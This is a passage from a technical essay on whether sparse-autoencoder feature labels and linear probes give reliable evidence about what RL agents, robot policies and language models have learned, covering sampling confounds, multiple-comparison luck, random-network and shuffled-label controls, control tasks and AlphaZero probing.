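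These experiments tested the agent's behaviour, not its features, but scoring a feature labelled "coin" on the same altered levels would show whether it follows the coin or the end wall. Even if the feature followed the coin everywhere, making the label correct, the agent would still run past the coin. The network could therefore contain an accurate coin detector that has little effect on where the agent goes.

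Langosco and colleagues found a second mismatch, inside the agent. One of the agent's outputs, the actor, chooses its moves, and the other, the critic, estimates the value function. The critic helps to train the actor but isn't needed to play. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there. But the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had apparently learned to keep moving right, while the critic had learned to assign a high value to reaching the wall.

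In many reinforcement learning agents, the actor and the critic share most of their layers, so an SAE trained on a shared layer can contain features that only the critic uses. For example, a feature labelled "end wall ahead" might be essential to the critic's value estimate but have no effect on the agent's moves.

### The policy determines the test data

Every label score is an average over the states the policy visits, so it can change with the policy or the set of levels even when the feature stays the same. Some states may never appear. In the original CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level, so no rollout contains a frame with the coin behind the player. A feature for "coin on screen" and one for "coin ahead" would get identical scores however many rollouts the researcher recorded.

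The way rollouts end also distorts the sample. Successful OpenVLA rollouts stop when the robot finishes the task, but failed ones run to a limit of 520 steps, so late frames come mostly from failures. Any feature that tracks elapsed time will therefore look like a failure detector. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* deals with this by comparing its predictor at every time step with a rule that always guesses the more common outcome. Ahmed and colleagues' tests on a physical robot had the opposite problem, because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% in their OpenVLA simulations.

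Frames from the same rollout are also far from independent. Consecutive frames are almost copies of each other, so a large number of frames can contain very little evidence. Statisticians have a standard approximation for averages over grouped data like this. If n frames come from rollouts of m frames each, and frames in the same rollout have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent observations is

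n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If frames within a rollout have a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 frames from ten 500-frame rollouts carry about as much information as 98 independent frames. A label that stays fixed for the whole rollout, such as whether the robot eventually succeeded, gives only ten values to match, however many frames the researcher recorded.

### Searching thousands of features

Ten labels are few enough for a feature to match all of them by luck. Suppose a meaningless feature is independently on or off with equal probability in each of ten rollouts. It matches success or failure in all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. A perfect match would be impressive for a feature chosen in advance, but an SAE with 2,048 independent features of this kind would contain two on average, and at least one about 86% of the time. A researcher who ranked the features and published the best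 two would be presenting noise as success detectors. With twenty rollouts, the expected number of perfect matches falls to 0.002, which almost removes the problem.

A real feature can rank high for a reason other than chance, since it may respond to a task the agent usually fails rather than to failure itself. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, three of the four strongest failure features have all of their top 30 rollouts in a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA succeeds at this task only 12% of the time, so 30 random attempts at it would include 3.6 successes on average. The top 30 rollouts for each of the three features include one success.

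If the ranking used all 50 recorded attempts at the task, a feature that recognised only moka pots would have at most one success about 3% of the time, so among a hundred such features, about three would do this well. The number of features specific to this task, out of 2,048, is unknown. Two of the top success features have the same weakness, because all their top rollouts come from a book-placing task that OpenVLA completes 80% of the time. Feature 480 is harder to explain this way because its top rollouts come from four tasks.

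Statistical methods can correct for large searches. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried one on a small language model to find which of the 512 most active features, out of an SAE's 32,768, help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. For each feature, the method generates a "knockoff", an artificial set of numbers that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if a classifier relies on it sufficiently more than on its knockoff. The threshold is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, and 129 features passed.

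A feature with a weak or duplicated signal can fail the test, so Enkhbayar goes too far in treating the remaining three quarters as noise or spurious correlations. The 10% guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is a poor fit for SAE features that are often exactly zero. Anyone applying the method to an agent would also need to account for the dependence between frames. The method tests whether a feature is associated with the label, so a feature related to the label only through a common cause could pass.

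### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Most labels describe only when a feature is active. In *From Input to Output*, an automated system described what activates each of 250 features in the language model Gemma 2 2B and which words become more likely when the feature is turned up. For 215 features, both descriptions passed the study's tests. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of those features.

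Most of these differences are mild. One feature is active on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another is active on text about eligibility for a programme and promotes "apply". A language model sorted the pairs, the researchers reviewed its decisions, and only near-identical meanings counted as the same. About 7% of the 215 features had no clear connection between what activates them and what they promote. One of these is active on the word "progress" and promotes British usages such as "whilst". The 70.7% figure therefore means that a correct description of what activates a feature usually leaves out something important about its effect, not that most of the labels are wrong.

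This matters even more for agents, because their features usually respond to situations but affect actions. A feature for "ghost on the left" could promote moving right or moving up, or have no effect. Even a label that names an action can be wrong about the effect. Ahmed and colleagues studied a robot policy called π0.5, in which one feature predicts that the arm is about to move in the +x direction. Holding this feature at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while doing the same to random features gave a share of 0.48. The policy clearly responds to the feature, but an engineer who raised it to increase movement in the +x direction would reduce that movement instead.

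Ahmed and colleagues don't think the feature is mislabelled. It does predict the move, and they report the same reversal for every direction that predicts it, including those found by trained probes. A feature can predict an action and push against it if, for example, it works like a brake that presses harder as the movement gets stronger. Whatever the explanation, the feature meets only half the definition of a unit of computation, because changing it changes the behaviour, but not in the way its description predicts.

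### An earlier case: saliency maps in Atari

Researchers had the same problem with an older tool, the saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the game screen to show where a change to the picture would most affect the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on such maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further test.

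Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible interpretations of their own. They trained agents on the Atari games Breakout and Amidar and used versions that let them edit the game state directly, for instance by moving an object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Maps often highlight a "tunnel" that the ball has cut through the bricks, but an experiment contradicted the general claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If the claim were true, the highlight should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight instead became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, and moving the ball and paddle across as well didn't restore it. The agent may still have learned something about tunnels in certain places.

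In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player. The agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died earlier. But the score stayed about equally prominent in the maps throughout, and the correlation between the change in prominence and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. So the maps highlighted something the agent depended on, but the score's prominence was of almost no use for predicting how much the agent's play would suffer when the score changed.

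The third reading was that enemies in Amidar become more prominent as they get closer, because the agent is watching out for them. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, the correlations between distance and prominence for the five enemies were −0.04, −0.30, 0.12, −0.28 and 0.05. Atrey and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial relationship. The fourth enemy's correlation has the expected sign and a reported p-value below 10⁻¹⁷, but it shrank to −0.03 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves. The third enemy's correlation also looks highly significant, but has the opposite sign. Such conflicts are unsurprising, because the frames all come from one episode and the p-values were calculated as if the frames were independent.

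### What held-out episodes and altered levels can settle

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration, and label scores are useful for the same purpose. Nobody can run a careful intervention for every pairing of a feature and a concept when there are thousands of features, so a label score is a reasonable way to decide which pairings to test. It can also rule out a label with little effort. If a feature is no more active with the coin visible than without it on levels where the coin's position varies, there is little reason to call it a coin feature.

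Testing on held-out episodes is a good way to filter out lucky matches. A meaningless feature that matched ten outcomes by chance has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten new ones. Ahmed and colleagues used such a test in their naming rule. They fixed the list of possible names in advance, chose a name for each feature on one set of episodes, and then tested it unchanged on others. For OpenVLA, these included new starting positions and a task that was not used to choose the names. To keep its name, a feature needed a precision of at least 0.9 and at least 50 activations, from five or more episodes. No single episode could supply more than half of the activations, which limits how much a run of near-identical frames can count. But the required recall was only 0.05, so a feature could keep the name "gripper closing next" even if it didn't activate for 95% of the closings.

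New episodes of the same kind can't separate two labels that always occur together. Separating them requires altered levels, like those with the moved coin, which can also include states the policy would never have reached by itself. The researcher should change only the test levels. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle any coin position at test time. Such changes to training can produce a better agent, but they don't show what a feature in the original agent was detecting.

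A feature can pass both kinds of test without being used by the agent if the feature and the agent's behaviour share a cause. In every altered CoinRun level, for example, a feature might follow the end wall and the agent might run towards it, while the layers that choose the move read some other part of the activation. The tests also don't show the direction of a feature's effect. In π0.5, every decision that Ahmed and colleagues labelled had at least one feature whose precision held up on new arrangements of the objects. But they didn't discover that the +x feature pushed the arm backwards until they changed the feature while the robot was moving.

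## Do label scores fall when the network or the features are random?

A score that detects what a network has learned should drop when the network has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by computing the same score on a random network or random features and comparing the results. Suppose that 80% of the features from a trained network pass a labelling test, and 75% of those from a random network also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that a feature came from the trained network by only 80/75, or about 1.07, which is almost no evidence. The labels may still be accurate even though their accuracy has little to do with learning.

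Researchers can randomise different parts of the procedure to find out where a label score comes from. If they randomise the agent's weights, any remaining score comes from the observations and the architecture. If they keep the trained agent but randomise the SAE's directions, any remaining score doesn't depend on the SAE having found the right directions. If they shuffle the labels, any remaining score comes from chance matches among the thousands of features searched.

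The main experiments on random weights and random directions used language models, and the clearest contrary evidence comes from networks that predict the next move in written game records. None of these networks acts in an environment for reward, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

### Random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

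- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input and output
- the trained model with its weights intact, but with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears

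The last version is a control that should fail, because the same word is represented differently each time it appears. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE and then took the fuzzing test on marked words.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with random embeddings stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control in explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces. In the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

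The scorer also probably did not rely on a cue such as Chen's middle-word rule. If it had, the control's features should have scored well too.

The random models' features tended to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t across its strongest examples. A feature that activates only on "goal" has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features from five models, likewise found that features for single words are concentrated in the first layer, where the network has done little processing of its input. A label such as "activates on the word 'goal'" is correct and easy to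 check, so it rightly gets a high score as a description, even in a random network.

A random network can produce such features if its input is already a sparse mixture. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of what is present, D holds a direction for each item, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same sparse list, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, so this holds only approximately. Still, in a simulation by Heap and colleagues, the output of a small random network looked like a sparse mixture.

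Random layers may also create sparsity. In another simulation, SAEs reconstructed sparse mixtures using a much sparser code than they used for structureless Gaussian data. The difference was much smaller after both kinds of data passed through a random two-layer network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The equation suggests that game-playing agents could have the same problem. An Atari screen is roughly a fixed background plus a few objects, so a random convolutional layer might pass on "ghost on the left" much as a random transformer passes on a word. The experiments covered only text, so this remains a guess. Heap and colleagues also say that their results don't show that features from trained models are meaningless. But an average score can't distinguish features that required training from features that were there at the start.

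### Random directions in the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the SAE instead. They began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, ordinary top-k, recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, top-k recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, at an explained variance of about 71%.

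Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The most common 8% of directions therefore account for

1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 0.55

or 55% of all activity. An SAE can get a long way towards a good reconstruction from the common directions alone. The situations that matter most to an agent, such as losing its last life, are often rare, so good reconstruction is weak assurance that the SAE has found them.

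Top-k is also the rule that DuPlessie and the OpenVLA study used, so its success here should count in their favour. Korznikov and colleagues dismiss that success as an artefact of the simplified data, because partly random top-k SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on a real language model. But nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so good benchmark scores for a random SAE can't show that the trained one missed them.

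Korznikov and colleagues ran their tests on real activations using a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with 73,728 features. They fixed the decoder at random directions, let the decoder move slightly from its random start, or fixed the encoder's weights at random values. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs. The probing score is the accuracy of predicting a concept from the single most relevant feature, where guessing gives 0.5.

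| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table shows that these figures come from different baselines. The probing score is from the fixed decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score is from the nearly fixed decoder, which does worse at probing.

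"Nearly fixed" also leaves more room than it seems to. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r, so it can become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Its cosine similarity with u is 0.6. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the constraint allows an alignment about thirty times better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any feature. That rules out a very close match, but not a useful partial one. The scores did hold up fairly well under a tighter constraint, though. With a required similarity of 0.95, causal editing was still 0.68 and probing 0.64.

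The causal editing score also needs a baseline. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact (for example, moving Paris to Japan) and how often it leaves other facts alone (people in Paris still speak French). An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so the fixed decoder's 0.55 is barely better than no edit, and the trained SAE's 0.72 is clearly better. At a later layer of the same model, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as no edit, so the similarity there is uninformative.

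The fixed encoder is the most relevant control for label scores because the encoder determines when a feature is active. Scores fall sharply with this control. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The headline 0.87 comes from a less severe test, because an SAE with a constrained decoder can still learn when to activate its features.

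Probing is less reassuring, because the partly random SAEs kept between 62% and 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The test picks the best feature out of tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will match a concept by chance. Across two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better than partly random ones in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. The other 19 can't establish that the two kinds were equally good, because each condition had only three training runs. Saying that the partly random SAEs matched the trained ones would be too strong, but a high probing score clearly doesn't require learned directions.

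Korznikov and colleagues also looked at example images for features in CLIP, a vision model, which is somewhat closer to an agent that sees a screen. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearer than random ones. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous too. They report no scores for this comparison.

### Noise and missed cases

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise in the main SAEBench tests by running them five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. Two single runs differ reliably only if the gap is at least 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one feature. By this standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in interpretability is larger than the noise, but the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in probing isn't. The thresholds exclude variation from retraining the SAE,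 which can be much larger. The threshold for causal editing is only 0.004, but the editing scores of trained SAEs in the Korznikov experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across training seeds.

When the tests removed 500 features, two of the scores fell as SAEs trained, which would mean that an SAE gets worse the more it learns. Both tests remove the features most associated with a label. One measures whether this makes a deliberately biased classifier less biased. The other measures whether it damages a classifier for that label more than classifiers for related labels.

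Chanin also compared four versions of one SAE design, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Automated interpretability wasn't one of the seven. The most reliable label-based test was a form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. By comparison, the near-perfect scores for the Hidden Rules agent are averages over eight concepts in one game.

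Even a reliable score can leave a feature's weakness undetected, because automated interpretability tests take their positive examples from passages where the feature was active and can leave out similar passages where it was inactive. To look for such passages, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activated the feature its sensitivity. The method uses no written label, so a badly worded label can't cause a low result.

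Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth. Human judges looked at 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature and found 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Poor imitations therefore don't explain the failures. Tian and colleagues had to drop about four fifths of their original sample, mainly because the features were too rare or didn't activate on shortened text, and the failure rate among those features is unknown. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider.

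A sensitivity test still needs a random-network control, because a feature that activates on every occurrence of the word "goal" in an untrained transformer would probably have excellent sensitivity. But the test is easy to adapt to games, where a researcher can put a ghost on the left of many new screens and count how often the "ghost on the left" feature activates.

### Board games, where the score does fall

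Interpretability scores sometimes separate trained from random networks well. Heap and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic found this in 2023 with a one-layer transformer. That result is consistent with the wider gap between trained and random networks in the smaller Pythia models.

In an online discussion of such comparisons, one researcher recalled, without giving data, that SAEs trained twice on the same network had found very similar directions (similarity above 0.95), while SAEs from a trained network and a randomised one had not (below about 0.3). Low similarity between different networks is also unsurprising, because each network has its own activation space, and even two equally well-trained networks might use quite different directions for the same concept.

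Karvonen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from two small transformers, one trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games and the other in 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The networks receive only the list of moves, from which a program can work out the board exactly. This gives 768 labels for chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), such as "knight on f3", and 128 for Othello.

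Their coverage score takes the best single feature for each label and averages the F1 scores:

Coverage = (1/n) Σ over labels c of maxⱼ F1(j, c)

Here n is the number of labels and j indexes the features. A feature counts as on when its activity exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

Board reconstruction allows features to work in groups. On 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature that predicts a label with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that the label was true whenever any of its features was on, then computed the F1 score of the whole predicted board. The best results were:

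| Network | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction almost disappears in the random networks. Coverage falls less, and in Othello even an uninformative feature can score high on it. Averaged over a full game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied, so a given colour is on a given square about 27% of the time. For an average square, a feature that was always on would have a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.4. The random network's coverage of 0.27 is therefore not evidence that it represents the board, and the trained network's 0.52 is weaker evidence than it appears. Reconstruction avoids this problem because an always-on feature can't reach a precision of 0.95.

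These exact labels separate trained from random networks much better than the free-text scores did in the larger Pythia models. That may be because they depend on the board position, which a network has to work out by combining many moves from the move list, rather than because they are exact. An equally exact label such as "the last move was a knight move" would probably still score well in a random network, just as single-word labels do. Karvonen and colleagues mention that many of their features reflect surface properties of this kind, but they don't score those features separately.

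The two experiments also differ in network size. The board-game networks have only eight layers, and random weights were easier to detect in small Pythia models too. Heap and colleagues suggest that the domain also matters, because concepts in language tend to be rare and to match the sparse structure of the text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

If the label's content matters, "knight on f3" would not be a useful test for an agent that sees the board, because even an untrained network would receive that fact as input. A better label would describe something absent from the observation. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues describe channels in a Sokoban agent that indicate where it will later push a box.

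### The same controls for an agent

The procedure needs some changes for an agent, because an untrained policy might never leave the first room of a game, and its own rollouts would then contain different situations and different labels. The researcher should record the trained agent's rollouts and feed the same observations through a copy of the network with random weights. If the policy has memory, the copy should process each rollout in order. The researcher should then train a new SAE of the same size on the copy's activations and run the same labelling test on it.

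When the network is untrained, action labels should still refer to what the trained agent did. An untrained network also computes action scores from its activations, so a feature could match that network's own preferred move without any learning. Predicting the trained agent's moves from the untrained network shows how much of the match comes from the observation alone.

The Hidden Rules agent would be convenient to test first, because its network is small and its bucket labels scored a perfect nAUC of 1.000. If the two rules are equally common and a random copy of the network preserves only the shape of the chosen object, shape features would predict the bucket with a precision of about 0.5. They would count only at thresholds from 0.30 to 0.50, which gives an nAUC of about 0.20/0.68, or 0.29. A score near 0.29 would show that the perfect result depends on training, while a much higher score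 would mean that the random copy also preserves information about earlier moves.

Training an SAE directly on the observations, which in Ms. Pacman are the screen's pixels, removes the agent altogether. If this SAE also produced a feature for losing the last life, the death animation and the display of spare lives would be enough to explain feature 1410. The comparison is imperfect because pixels and hidden activations differ in number and scale, so the random copy is still useful for separating the architecture's contribution from the image's.

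To test the SAE with label scores, a researcher can keep the trained agent and freeze the SAE's encoder at random weights. Freezing the decoder at random weights is more useful for reconstruction and for interventions, where a feature's direction matters. A researcher can also compare a named feature with randomly chosen features from the same SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes such matched comparisons, with confidence intervals, for a small network that forecasts stock-market volatility.

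Shuffling labels frame by frame would make the control too easy to beat, because real labels stay the same over long runs of nearly identical frames. It is better to exchange whole label sequences between rollouts of similar length, or to shift each sequence in time. For a label that covers an entire rollout, such as success, the researcher can shuffle the outcomes between rollouts. After each shuffle, the search for the best feature has to start again from the beginning. If b of B shuffles produce a best score at least as high as the real one, then

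p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Ten rollouts with five successes allow only 252 arrangements of the outcomes, so even a perfect match can't give a p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004. Shuffling success labels between rollouts of different tasks would not fix the moka-pot problem, because a feature that recognises a difficult task would easily score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling within each task removes that advantage.

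If a label score falls sharply under all of these controls, that is good evidence that the network learned the labelled information during training and that the SAE separated it out. The actor may still not use that information. For example, a feature for CoinRun's end wall could pass all of these tests even if only the critic used it.

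## Do probes give better evidence than labelled features?

An SAE learns its directions without labels, so it may not learn a feature that matches the concept a researcher is studying. A probe avoids this problem because it is a simple model, usually linear, that the researcher trains to predict a chosen label from the agent's activations. Probes often predict labels better than single SAE features do. But accurate prediction doesn't show that the agent uses the information, and the probe may have computed part of the label itself.

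### Starting from the label

To train a probe for "ghost on the left", a researcher records the activation x on many frames and marks each frame 1 or 0, depending on whether the ghost is there. The probe computes

probability of "ghost on the left" = σ(p · x + b)

where p is a list of weights, b is an offset, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts p and b until the probabilities fit the marks, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then scores the probe on new frames. If the label is a number, such as the distance to the ghost, the probe leaves out σ and training minimises the squared error.

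The weights p define a direction in activation space, as an SAE feature does. Together, an SAE's directions are trained to reconstruct the whole activation, whereas a probe's direction is trained only to predict one label. If information about the ghost is spread over ten features, each one may match the label poorly, but a probe can combine the information from all ten. However, a probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to test for.

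A probe also has more freedom to fit its label. Choosing the best feature allows only 2,048 options, while a linear probe can set every weight separately. With d weights and an offset, it can perfectly fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 activations, unless they all lie in one hyperplane. Testing on new frames exposes this kind of overfitting only if those frames don't repeat things the probe could have memorised.

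### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that choose each word's part of speech from 45 tags. Such a probe could work like a dictionary, recognising the word "dog" from the activation and remembering that it is a noun. The network would then have supplied only the word's identity, while the probe itself would have learned which part of speech goes with it.

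Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
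| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise nearly all of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective.

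Probes with similar accuracy can also differ in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

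Some papers dispute whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. In real text, for example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so the paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, and its probes don't need tuning to make them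 selective.

In an agent, the confound is often the time step or the level rather than the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn it only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported in the main text did better than this second control, so they were detecting more than position.

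The same two controls would suit a probe that predicts whether a robot will fail, with time steps in place of positions. If the probe did no better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each time step, its predictions would depend on little more than the time step. But even a very selective probe could detect information that the agent doesn't use. Control tasks can't rule this out, because they test what the probe has learned without changing the agent's activations to see how its actions change.

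### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known probes of a reinforcement learning agent. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations, but the probes examine only the network. Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers for a chess position.

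For these probes, a concept is any function of the position that a program can calculate. Some concepts are simple, such as whether the player still has both bishops. Others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores such things as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins. For concepts with numerical values, they trained linear probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. The score was

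r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The researchers repeated this for every layer at many stages of training. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the board itself. Many concepts became predictable at about the same early stage, when the network's move choices were also changing rapidly. A second training run produced very similar results. The test positions always came from the same human games, so these changes can't have come from AlphaZero visiting different positions as it improved.

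A layer can't contain information about the position that wasn't already in the input, but it can make that information easier to extract. A rising r² therefore means that a linear probe can extract the concept more easily. Comparing a layer with the input isn't quite a fair test of how much the network contributes. The input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has more than twice as many, which can make linear prediction easier even if the network is untrained. The increase in r² during training is more convincing because the layer stays the same size.

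McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on a "random concept", which assigns an independent random number to every position. This is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. Memorising the numbers for the training positions doesn't help a probe predict the numbers for new ones, so even a probe with a large capacity to memorise should fail on the test set. The control could expose a leak between the training and test data, but it can't measure how much a probe gains by memorising patterns that occur in both.

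The concepts also helped to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the best predictors were mostly about material, meaning the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important later. The researchers describe their probes as measuring correlation and not causation, so this result doesn't show that AlphaZero learned to take king safety into account, though it may have.

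### Ordinary probes against SAE features

A researcher can also train a probe on an SAE's features instead of the raw activations, which might combine a probe's accuracy with inputs that a person can interpret. The broadest test of this idea, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), uses language models and 113 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, the researchers selected the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear probe on only those.

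They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the best method on separate validation data, first with and then without SAE probes among the options, and compared the resulting test scores. Choosing by test score would have favoured whichever side had more variants to try. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some training labels were wrong. Overall, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of tasks.

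An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information. Researchers hoped it would arrange the information so that it was easier to learn from a few examples or carried over better to new conditions. One feature did not carry over well to French. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was not active at all on the French translation of the phrase, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", described only the English examples.

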